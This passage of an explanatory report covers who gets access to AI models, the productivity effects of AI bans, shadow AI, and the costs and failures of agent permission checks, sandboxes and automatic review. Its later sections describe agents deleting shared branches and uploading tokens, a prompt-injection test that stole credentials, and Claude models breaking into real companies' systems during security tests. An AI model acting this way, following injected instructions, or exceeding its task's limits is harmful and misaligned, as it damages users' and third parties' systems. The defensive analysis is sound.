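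A head start seems most useful to organisations that can change the code themselves. Mozilla could find a flaw, fix it and ship the fix in its next release, while Anthropic had to wait for volunteer maintainers. Giving more people a model that finds flaws will help little if the same maintainers have to read all the reports. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in model credits for organisations that help open-source projects with patching and related work. These credits pay for computing, so they will help only if the model also takes over much of the checking and repair.

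KIberblick's own scanning service takes the other approach and checks every finding before reporting it. KIberblick says maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 flaws the service reported in 15 projects. The sample is small and KIberblick has an interest in the result, but sending fewer and better reports probably gets a larger share of them fixed.

### What defenders pay to prove who they are

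*Fuck your AI safeguards*, a November 2026 post on the blog ./techtipsy, describes how a safeguard stopped Claude Code while the engineer who writes the blog was fixing a flaw in his own product. He objected to the verification programme because he would have to hand over an identity document, wait several business days and lose any exemption from data retention, with no promise of approval. Instead, he used open-weight models such as GLM 5.3, hosted in the European Union, to confirm the flaw, fix it and check the fix.

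Two of his complaints are weaker under the current rules. The target for Defense Access is now two days, and an organisation that already has a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work. His objection to showing a passport is harder to answer. ID checks make it harder for banned users to return under another name, but honest applicants bear the risk of a leak, and they can't change their faces as easily as a password. Attackers can also use the open-weight models he chose instead, so the main effect of the safeguard on this task was that Anthropic lost a user.

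Even two days can be too long in an emergency. Someone who applied at the start of the Hugging Face break-in could have spent most of the attack waiting. Applying in advance is easy for a security team, but a small organisation that has never had an incident is much less likely to do it. After approval, Mythos takes about five more business days to become available through outside cloud providers.

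Data retention is a particular problem for incident responders, whose logs may contain passwords and customers' details. Anthropic requires it because someone who passes the checks may still misuse the model later. Anthropic announced a proposed solution with Fable 5.1, which is to store the data on infrastructure that the customer controls. This would avoid much of the problem, but the system is not yet generally available.

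### Who can't get in

An independent penetration tester can get help with defensive work from both companies but can't apply for either one's attack-testing tier. Limiting that tier to organizations makes some sense, because an employer can require managed devices and background checks, and it has more to lose than an individual if someone misuses the model. But access then depends on where people work, so a skilled researcher with a long public record can get less of it than a new employee of an approved firm.

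Access also depends on location. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that it could be forced to share its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A hospital's security team could therefore be denied access because of what its government might do. These rules make more sense for writing exploits than for reading malware, which probably gives attackers less extra help.

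### Blocks after approval and stolen accounts

Approved users still run into refusals, as both companies warn them. At OpenAI, a separate safety system may block a request, or the model itself may decline it. A request can also be refused because the user hasn't turned on Daybreak, which is off by default. OpenAI also removed some individuals' access because of an error in its verification process and asked them to reapply, without promising to restore it. Approved teams therefore have reason to test the tasks they expect to need.

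Verification also makes an account worth stealing, because the thief gets the owner's approved access. In the example at the start of this section, the approved group contained 10 attackers among 5,410 people. If attackers took over 45 of the defenders' accounts, fewer than one in 100, attackers' share of the group would rise above 1 percent, and the developer should start blocking the whole group again.

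Both companies have tightened account security for this reason. OpenAI requires individual members to use a physical security key with credentials that can't be copied to another device. It also accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, it will stop accepting API keys for that tier.

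This protection can also lock out the rightful owner. An individual OpenAI member who loses every sign-in method must use a recovery key and then wait 48 hours. A member who has also lost the recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

None of this stops an approved person who decides to do harm. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Neither company's programme pages report how many attackers pass the checks or how many legitimate applicants fail them. The companies could measure the first by hiring testers to apply with false credentials, and the second by having outside experts review a sample of rejected applications.

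### Private companies as gatekeepers

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. This gives Anthropic and OpenAI considerable power over security firms, some of which may compete with the two companies' own security products.

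Somebody has to decide who gets access, and the developer can at least act quickly when it sees misuse. Anthropic also relies partly on credentials from independent bodies, such as testing accreditations, so the judgement isn't entirely its own. Government involvement doesn't necessarily make the decisions fairer. In June, the US order barred foreign users from Mythos 5 whatever work they did. An independent appeal would help more, because it could give rejected applicants a reason and a chance to correct mistakes while still letting the developer suspend an account during an attack.

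## How much work is lost when people lose access to AI?

People who lose access to one AI model rarely lose access to all of them. They switch to another model, get around the block, or go back to working as they did before, so how much work they lose depends on how good those alternatives are. Researchers have measured the loss after two sudden interruptions, Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 and the 19 days in 2026 when nobody could use Claude Fable 5. They mostly studied programmers, because public code has a record of who wrote what and when.

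### Separating a ban from everything else

The ban began a week before Easter, when many people work less anyway, so comparing Italian programmers before and after it would be misleading. Researchers therefore use difference-in-differences, a method that takes the change among the Italian programmers and subtracts the change in a similar group that kept its access. In this invented example, the figures are code changes per week.

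| | Week before the ban | Week after it began | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| France | 80 | 76 | −4 |

French output fell by 4 without any ban. If Italian output would have fallen by 4 as well, the ban caused only the remaining 6:

(90 − 100) − (76 − 80) = −6.

The estimate is only as reliable as that assumption. If Italians left for Easter earlier than the French, the drop in their work would be wrongly attributed to the ban. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups' output rose and fell together before the ban. They also compare each programmer with their own earlier work, so it doesn't matter if one country has more productive programmers.

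### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy until 28 April. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) notes that the decision was a surprise and wasn't a response to ChatGPT's economic effects. Programmers had no time to prepare, so changes in their work are easier to attribute to the ban.

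An early study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. It compared over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The 50 percent figure is the drop in the chance that a user published a release, a version of a program ready for others to download. On an average day, about 2.4 percent of the users who listed an employer published one, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. The sample had roughly 960 such users in Italy, so about 12 fewer of them published a release each day. The margin of error is huge, ranging from a fall of about 10 percent to about 90 percent. These users' total activity on GitHub didn't change significantly, and neither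 did anything the study measured among users who listed no employer.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also found signs that people evaded the ban. Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of a hard-to-block version of the anonymity network Tor rose by about 9 percent over the week. The study suggests that programmers lost time looking for a way around the ban and recovered once they found one. If so, the fall in releases reflects the nuisance of a sudden block more than the value of ChatGPT.

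The paper that replaced this one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), does not include the 50 percent figure. It covers over 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison group and uses data from four working days on each side of the ban. Its main measure is now whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day. It also includes a count of how often users closed an "issue", a logged bug or task.

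| Users | Did any productive work that day | Change during the ban | Closed an issue that day | Change during the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.1% | +0.6 points | 1.4% | −0.5 points |
| Accounts opened in 2017 or later | 23.4% | +1.9 points | 0.9% | −0.2 points |
| Older accounts | 22.9% | −0.8 points | 2.0% | −0.8 points |

Overall, the ban had no significant effect on whether people worked, but it cut the chance of closing an issue by nearly a third. This drop was concentrated among experienced users, though it was only borderline significant for them. Less experienced users became slightly more active, which was also borderline significant. There was much clearer evidence that projects accepted more of their proposed changes.

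Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT may have been giving less experienced programmers answers that they couldn't tell were wrong. They cite a study in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. They also think ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. Models have improved greatly since early 2023, so even if the first explanation is right, we can infer little from it about the effect of losing a current model. GitHub account age is also a crude measure of experience, since a veteran programmer who joined in 2018 counts as a beginner.

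A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found a real loss. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it, counting each user's new projects, code updates and pull requests, which are proposals to add a change to a project. The total fell by 6.4 percent during the ban, with a margin of error from roughly 2 to 10 percent, and returned to normal when ChatGPT came back. Italian users averaged about six of these contributions a week, so the typical loss was about 0.4 a week, or one and a half over the ban. Contributions fell by 15.2 percent among the newest quarter of users and didn't change significantly among the others.

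Bonabi and colleagues also credit ChatGPT with helping programmers learn and share knowledge, but the evidence for this is weaker. Users took up 8.4 percent fewer new programming languages during the ban, a fall that could be due to chance. Reviews and discussions of other people's code were 9.6 percent higher after the ban ended than in the weeks before it began. But users had ChatGPT in both periods, and losing it in between had no significant effect on this activity, so something else may well have caused the rise.

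### Why the Italian studies disagree

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Part of the ban behind the main result | 2 working days | 4 working days | 4 weeks |
| Main measure | Whether a user published a release | Whether a user did any productive work that day | Number of contributions per week |
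| Main result | About −50% | No significant change | −6.4% |

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short for the damage to appear, because software takes weeks to design, code and test. But in their own weekly figures, the largest fall, 7.9 percent, came in the first week of the ban.

The choice of measure probably matters too. A programmer who makes five changes in a day instead of ten still counts as active in the 2024 study, but in the longer study his output has halved. Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they count contributions, so the measure can't be the whole explanation. But their finding of "no significant change" is also compatible with a modest fall in the amount of work, since the margin of error runs from a 4 percent fall in the chance of being active to a 9 percent rise.

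The results for newer users are harder to reconcile. They did better without ChatGPT in Kreitmeir and Raschky's study and much worse in Bonabi and colleagues' study. Kreitmeir and Raschky split their users at the median, so their "less experienced" half includes people who had been on GitHub for six years, whereas Bonabi and colleagues looked at the newest quarter. Perhaps losing access hurt real beginners but helped people with a few years' experience, though neither study tests this.

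The studies even disagree about what Italians could use instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were available. Bonabi and colleagues write that neither had launched in Europe, and Bertomeu and colleagues also date Bard's European launch to July. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code as they type. Output fell by 5.2 percent in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 percent in other projects. Bonabi and colleagues treat these figures as similar, and the difference could easily be due to chance, but we would expect such a difference if Copilot made up for some of the lost access.

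People who relied on ChatGPT probably lost more than 6.4 percent. That figure is an average over all the Italian users in the study, including those who had never tried ChatGPT. If one in three had been using it and the others lost nothing, those who had been using it lost about 19 percent on average. Some people also kept using it through a VPN, which lowers the measured loss. Bonabi and colleagues think VPNs made little difference because the results are the same for the first week alone, when few people would have set one up. But Italian searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, so many people may have been using ChatGPT again by the end of that week.

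### Firms, investors and analysts

During Italy's ChatGPT ban, the share prices of some firms fell much more than the output of Italian programmers. Bertomeu and colleagues classified firms by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or assist. The more exposed Italian firms lost about 9 percent of their value relative to less exposed ones, after adjusting for how similar firms elsewhere in Europe performed. Smaller and younger firms did worst. The Italian stock market as a whole didn't change significantly, so the 9 percent is a gap between groups of firms, not a loss to the whole economy.

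Losing a chatbot for four weeks can't plausibly explain a gap that large. A firm worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only 1/180 of its value, or about 0.6 percent, if it made no profit for a month. Investors must have been expecting further restrictions or reacting to something else. The exposed firms' shares also showed no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT came back, which fits a fear of future regulation better than a temporary loss of work.

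Financial analysts provide better evidence of work that didn't get done. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same company, so company news affected both groups. The Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban, and the effect was stronger among those whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing. Forecasts also became less accurate. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares widened, which usually means traders are less sure how much other traders know.

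### Losing the best model

When a US export control order took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, its users lost much less work than Italians had in 2023. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during the three days between its release and suspension with 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 and never appeared to use Fable 5. Claude Code can record which model helped with a piece of work, and Hua used these records to identify which models each programmer used.

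The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days. It was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The data are therefore consistent with a small benefit, no benefit or slight harm, but a benefit of more than about four points is unlikely. The programmers also kept opening pull requests at about the same rate, averaging 4.8 a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it returned.

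These programmers lost access to their best model but could still use others. In the three days when Fable 5 was first available, 82 percent of the pull requests that Hua tracked named it. During the suspension, 75 percent named Opus 4.8 instead. That model was still very capable, having scored 69.2 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, compared with 80.0 percent for Fable 5. Hua attributes the result to programmers mostly giving AI tasks that the older model can already do. They had also had Fable 5 for only three days, which is hardly long enough to come to depend on it.

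The merge rate is also a crude measure of productivity. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95 percent themselves, and 90 percent had no approval from anybody else. The typical merge came less than half an hour after the author opened the pull request. So a merge mostly shows that the programmer considered the work finished, not how long it took, how difficult it was or whether it was any good. The merge rate was already about 93 percent before Fable 5 came out, so even a perfect model could have raised it by only about seven points.

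Hua also tried measures with more room to improve. The share of pull requests merged within an hour, which had been about 74 percent, didn't change, although the margin of error was nearly six points in each direction. When programmers moved to newer models on other occasions in 2026, their merge rate fell by 0.9 points, and they merged 2.4 percent more pull requests per week than programmers who didn't switch. The confidence interval for the weekly figure runs from −4.9 to +10.2 percent. Most employers would welcome a 10 percent gain, which would be larger than the average loss that Bonabi and colleagues found in Italy. Hua didn't find a gain in finished work but couldn't rule out a fairly valuable one, so the paper's title is a little too strong.

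After Fable 5 came back, only 27 percent of these programmers' tracked pull requests named it. A third no longer named any model, mostly because of one prolific programmer's settings. Excluding those, Fable 5's share was about 41 percent, still half of what it had been. Subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and Anthropic had just released another model, Sonnet 5, but people who had badly missed Fable 5 would presumably still have gone back to it faster.

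### Time saved and work finished

Workers who lose access to AI can lose time without their employer losing any output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), a study funded by the Bank of Korea, used a representative survey of Korean workers. About 52 percent used generative AI for work, and it cut working time by 3.8 percent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. But Suh and Oh found that workers who saved more time increased their output barely more than others did, and that workers mostly spent the saved time on leisure while at work.

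If that is typical, banning AI might leave output almost unchanged while workers lose an hour and a half of slack time every week. An employer who looked only at output would conclude that the ban did no harm, but the workers would disagree, and some might quit.

Output can also depend on steps that AI doesn't speed up. In 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity far more than it raised releases of finished software, as we would expect if writing code is only part of the job. Suppose a release takes 30 hours of writing code and 70 hours of planning, reviewing and testing. If AI doubles the speed of writing code, the release takes 85 hours instead of 100, and the team can publish about 18 percent more releases. Losing the AI would then halve the speed of coding but reduce releases by only 15 percent.

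Counting code changes may overstate how much finished work a ban prevents, while counting only releases may miss the extra effort needed to keep them coming. The Italian figures are also a poor guide to what would happen if programmers lost all AI today, because in 2023 programmers were asking a chatbot questions, whereas agents now write whole pull requests. The loss would probably be much larger than 6.4 percent, at least until people readjusted.

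### When employers ban AI

Employers restrict AI mainly because they fear staff will give confidential information to an outside company. Samsung banned generative AI in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Complete bans seem to be less common than partial limits, though the evidence comes from small samples. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed managers at 27 Australian water, energy and communications organisations. Only a few of the organisations blocked all unapproved tools. Most preferred to monitor staff, and many provided an approved tool such as Microsoft Copilot. All blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on government advice.

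Many employees break workplace rules on AI. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, in which 58 percent of employees regularly used AI for work. Forty-four percent admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61 percent had avoided revealing when they used it. Not all of the 44 percent defied a ban, since someone who puts a customer's details into an approved chatbot may also be breaking a policy.

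Shadow AI is the use of AI tools that an employer hasn't approved. Managers at 26 of the 27 Australian organisations said it was happening there, and some thought 80 or 90 percent of staff did it. The other organisation had blocked unapproved tools early on. This is some evidence that a strict ban can work, but it is a single case, and the managers there could report only what they had seen. Managers elsewhere warned that a ban pushes people onto their own phones and laptops, where the employer can't see what they do.

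People gave mostly practical reasons for using shadow AI. They wanted to draft reports faster or understand complicated regulations, and approved tools were late, expensive or worse than the unapproved ones. Some of these organisations plan their budgets four or five years ahead, so a manager who hadn't foreseen chatbots may have had no money for one. People who had got used to ChatGPT in the meantime often kept using it after the approved tool arrived.

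Some workers also lose far more than others under a ban. Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, interviewed 39 blind and low-vision people who work in software. They used AI to interpret diagrams, check the appearance of a program and search through long error logs. Without it, they would have had to do these tasks slowly or with a sighted colleague's help. Eight of them worked for companies that banned AI, and five of those eight used it secretly. One described the choice as keeping quiet about it or accepting "lower productivity and being slower". AI was also riskier for them because its mistakes are harder to spot with a screen reader. Cha and colleagues recommend that employers allow AI as a disability accommodation, which would remove much of this loss without lifting the ban for everyone.

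There is less evidence about whether the type of policy matters. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 224 European workers who used ChatGPT in their jobs, apparently in early 2024. Workers whose employers had a policy on generative AI knew more about how ChatGPT stores data and used it for a wider range of tasks. The type of policy made no detectable difference to how they used it. These are correlations, and employers who write AI policies may simply have better-informed staff. The survey also left out anyone who had stopped using ChatGPT because of a ban, so it can't be used to judge how well bans work.

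### What bans do to data security

Staff at the Australian organisations had put engineering drawings, draft submissions to regulators and code containing personal information into public chatbots. One organisation's monitoring software raised over 1,300 alerts in a month. But no one reported a major incident, and several managers considered the leaks minor. They may be right, though organisations can't easily tell what has happened to a document on someone else's servers.

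IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, which Canale and Soulis also cite, found that one in five of the breached organisations had suffered a breach involving shadow AI. Those with a lot of shadow AI paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. The study covered only organisations that had suffered a breach, so it can't show how often shadow AI leads to one.

The $670,000 difference is also a correlation. Suppose poor monitoring adds $1 million to the cost of any breach, and shadow AI adds nothing. If 80 percent of the organisations with a lot of shadow AI have poor monitoring, compared with 13 percent of the others, their average breach costs will differ by $670,000. In that case, getting rid of the shadow AI wouldn't save any money, but better monitoring would.

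Banning AI tools could reduce or increase the amount of confidential information that leaves an organisation, which is what matters for security. Any use that continues after a ban counts as shadow AI. So even if shadow AI makes breaches more expensive, it doesn't follow that employers should ban more tools.

An imaginary company has 600 people who use a public chatbot on their work computers, and each tries to upload something confidential twice a month. Monitoring software stops half of these 1,200 uploads, so 600 get through. The company then bans the chatbot, and anyone who ignores the ban switches to a personal phone, which the software can't monitor.

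| Policy | People still using the public chatbot | Confidential uploads that get through each month |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 600 | 600 |
| Ban that 60% obey | 240 | 480 |
| Ban that 40% obey | 360 | 720 |
| Approved tool that half switch to, with monitoring of the rest | 300 | 300 |

In this example, the ban improves security only if the share of people who obey it is larger than the share of uploads that monitoring would have stopped. A company with no monitoring loses less from a ban, because it couldn't see the uploads anyway. The calculation slightly understates the benefit of bans, since getting a long document into a chatbot on a phone takes more effort and some people won't bother. It also favors the approved tool by assuming that the supplier keeps the company's data safe.

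With those assumptions, the ban would have to stop more than 75 percent of users to do better than the approved tool, and those people would lose whatever help the chatbot had given them. That is why several of the Australian organisations provided an approved tool before blocking the public ones. The approved tool has to be good enough that people want to use it, and some staff at these organisations still preferred ChatGPT.

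## What do permission checks and sandboxes cost AI agents?

Employees ignore bans on chatbots mostly because the bans slow them down, and people who use AI agents treat permission checks much the same way. But more can go wrong with an agent, because it runs commands itself, while a bad command from a chatbot does nothing until somebody runs it. An agent's limits therefore have to cover the files it may change, the networks it may reach, the credentials (passwords and access keys) it may use and the commands it may run.

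The wording of a command often isn't enough to tell whether it is harmful. Deleting an old branch, a parallel copy of a project's code, is fine when nobody needs it, but it can be a serious loss if a colleague is still working on it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from its internal log of agent incidents. One agent deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. In each case, the agent went further than the user intended while trying to finish its task.

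### One task under four sets of limits

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to update a library in a payment system, run the tests and clean up old branches. The agent needs 40 minutes of working time and takes 100 actions besides reading files. In one of these actions, it mistakenly tries to delete branches from a shared server while colleagues are still using those branches. Each approval takes 30 seconds on average, mostly because the engineer is busy with something else, and an automatic check takes one second.

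| Limits | Prompts | Total time | What happens to the mistaken deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer approves every action | 100 | 90 minutes | It goes ahead if the engineer clicks "approve" |
| Sandbox with free action inside | 16 | 48 minutes | It fails unless someone has allowed the agent to change that server |
| Automatic review of risky actions | Usually none | 42 minutes | It goes ahead if the reviewer misses it |
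| None | None | 40 minutes | It goes ahead |

A sandbox is an environment where the agent can reach only approved files and network addresses. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in the company's own use, and the 16 prompts are based on that figure. The other inputs are invented, and the table leaves out sandbox setup time.

In this example, approving every action adds 50 minutes to the task, more than doubling its length. The sandbox saves 42 of those minutes, and automatic review saves 48.

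Ranking the setups by worst possible damage gives a different order. With no limits, the agent can do anything the engineer's account can do, which might include deleting customer records. The worst case is the same when the engineer approves every action, because the engineer can approve anything. It is also the same under automatic review if the reviewer makes a mistake. Only the sandbox firmly limits the damage. If it works and nobody grants an exception, the agent can ruin the project folder and misuse the connections it has, but it can't touch anything else.

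### Approval fatigue

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. This doesn't prove that the prompts are useless, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 percent of the actions if 97 percent were safe.

Anthropic had a research vendor run coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers to find out whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943, and the testers would still have had to answer every prompt.

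Approval fatigue, the usual explanation that people stop reading prompts after seeing many of them, accounts for only part of the problem. The testers rejected about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, so they missed most of them even when they were fresh.

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and users catch 13.6 percent of those, they answer about 7,350 prompts for each dangerous action they stop. At 30 seconds a prompt, that takes about 61 hours. An automatic reviewer that catches 89 percent of dangerous actions and takes one second per action needs about 19 minutes for each one it stops.

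The experiment probably makes people look somewhat worse than they are. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Anthropic also benefits if customers stop supervising each step, because they can then give its agents longer tasks. Even so, these objections can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6 and 89 percent.

People do pay attention to some questions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them before starting work, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Plans are easier to judge than single commands, and far less frequent. Asking people about a few large decisions should therefore give more protection per interruption than asking about many small ones.

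Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn the protection off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Sixty-two percent of users have either used that setting or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. If users catch 13.6 percent of dangerous actions in three quarters of sessions and none in the rest, they catch about 10 percent overall. A slightly less strict check that people leave on could easily catch more.

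### Sandboxes and their gaps

The operating system enforces the limits of Claude Code's sandbox, so they also apply to any program the agent starts. The agent can change files in its working folder but not outside it, and its network traffic passes through a separate program that allows only approved addresses. Anthropic says both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send private files to an attacker, and without the file limit, it could tamper with the system and escape the sandbox.

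This protection takes work to maintain. Someone has to configure each new tool and approve any task that needs the wider network or the rest of the computer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes other problems that come with stronger isolation. Claude Cowork is an agent for office workers, who can't be expected to judge shell commands, so Anthropic first ran it entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic later moved the part that controls the agent outside and kept only code execution inside, which it says made little difference to security. Customers' security teams also couldn't use their monitoring software to track activity inside the virtual machine. They can export event logs afterwards, but the logs don't let them watch an attack as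 it happens.

A sandbox also can't stop misuse of a connection it allows. Cowork has to reach Anthropic's servers to function, and an outside researcher showed that files could be sent over that connection to someone else's account. Anthropic now checks which account the traffic belongs to as well as where it is going.

In other cases, a sandbox is the only defence likely to work. During an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but told it to send credentials to an outside address. It sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A check that compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes would have allowed this, because the instruction came from the user. Blocking the outgoing connection, or keeping the credentials where the agent couldn't read them, would have prevented the theft even if the agent followed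 the prompt.

### How automatic review goes wrong

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project without review, because the user can easily undo such edits. A classifier checks riskier actions in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons carefully about whatever the first flagged. Anthropic tested the original version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of agents overstepping, and 1,000 invented attempts to send data out.

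| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overstepping missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents about 810 wrongful blocks in every 10,000 harmless actions but lets through more dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage is worth using if letting through a dangerous action is no more than about 780 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

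A wrongful block usually wastes little time, because the agent learns why it was blocked and tries a safer way. It stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If each wrongful block wastes a minute, 780 of them waste 13 hours. Deleting a branch that someone can restore from a backup does less harm than losing those hours, but wiping a customer database does far more. This supports Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

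The 17 percent figure is imprecise because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

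Anthropic has since improved the classifier, which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had attacked with invented harmful actions. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, including on a set that Anthropic never saw, but it missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught.

The evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic reports no rates for unflagged sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode than with manual approval, auto mode's share will be lower even if it is no safer.

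Anthropic also says that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests. Some of that gain may be because keener users adopted it first, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. But agents can now work for hours without supervision, which is impossible if a person has to approve every command.

### Hostile instructions in what an agent reads

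In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a code comment. The agent may then follow those instructions instead of the user's. Refusing to read anything from outside would prevent this but would make the agent useless for much of its work.

An influential early defence, CaMeL, separates the decision about what to do from the reading of untrusted text. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described it in their 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the latest invoice to their accountant:

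1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to find the invoice, look up the accountant's address and send the email.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the incoming emails and extracts the information that the program needs.
3. A separate piece of software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of information came from and checks it against security rules before every action.

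If one of the emails contains an instruction to send the invoice to a stranger, the instruction can't add a step to the program, and a rule can forbid sending invoices to an address taken from an untrusted email. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents that handle untrusted data, with provable security. The same kind of agent without the defence completed 84 percent, seven percentage points more. The security guarantee covers only actions that the rules forbid, so a hostile email could still make the agent's summary of the inbox false.

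Most newer defences make attacks less likely to succeed without ruling them out. Auto mode scans what the agent reads for hostile instructions and adds a warning when it finds some. The classifier that approves actions isn't given that material, so hidden instructions can't reach it directly. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this in July 2026, running each of 72 attack scenarios ten times on each model.

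| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without review | Attacks that succeeded with automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | 0.09% | 0% |
| OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Automatic review made little difference for the Claude models in this test because they resisted nearly every attack without it. About two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.09 percent. For Codex, review stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic says OpenAI has since updated Codex's reviewer, which could change the result.

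An attack could still succeed despite the zero successes recorded, especially since 72 scenarios can't cover everything an attacker might try. Repeated attempts also help attackers. In a Gray Swan test of the older Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1 percent of single attempts worked, but 5 to 6 percent of attacks worked when the attacker could make 100 attempts and learn from each failure.

Anthropic doesn't report how many legitimate tasks the agents completed in the Trajectory Labs test. An agent that refused to do anything would also score zero, so the result doesn't show whether the newer defences prevent less legitimate work than CaMeL does. The low rate of wrongful blocks in auto mode suggests they might, but that figure comes from an earlier version and a different set of tasks.

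### Four break-ins during tests

The July break-in at Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found that Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during four security tests. It disclosed three of the cases on 30 July 2026 and the fourth on 9 September. One outside company had built all four tests. In each, the model was given a fictional target to break into and instructions saying it had no internet access, but it did have access because the environment was misconfigured.

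| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task | Anthropic hadn't yet studied this in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name matched the fictional target's and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
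| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually realised that the target was real and stopped |

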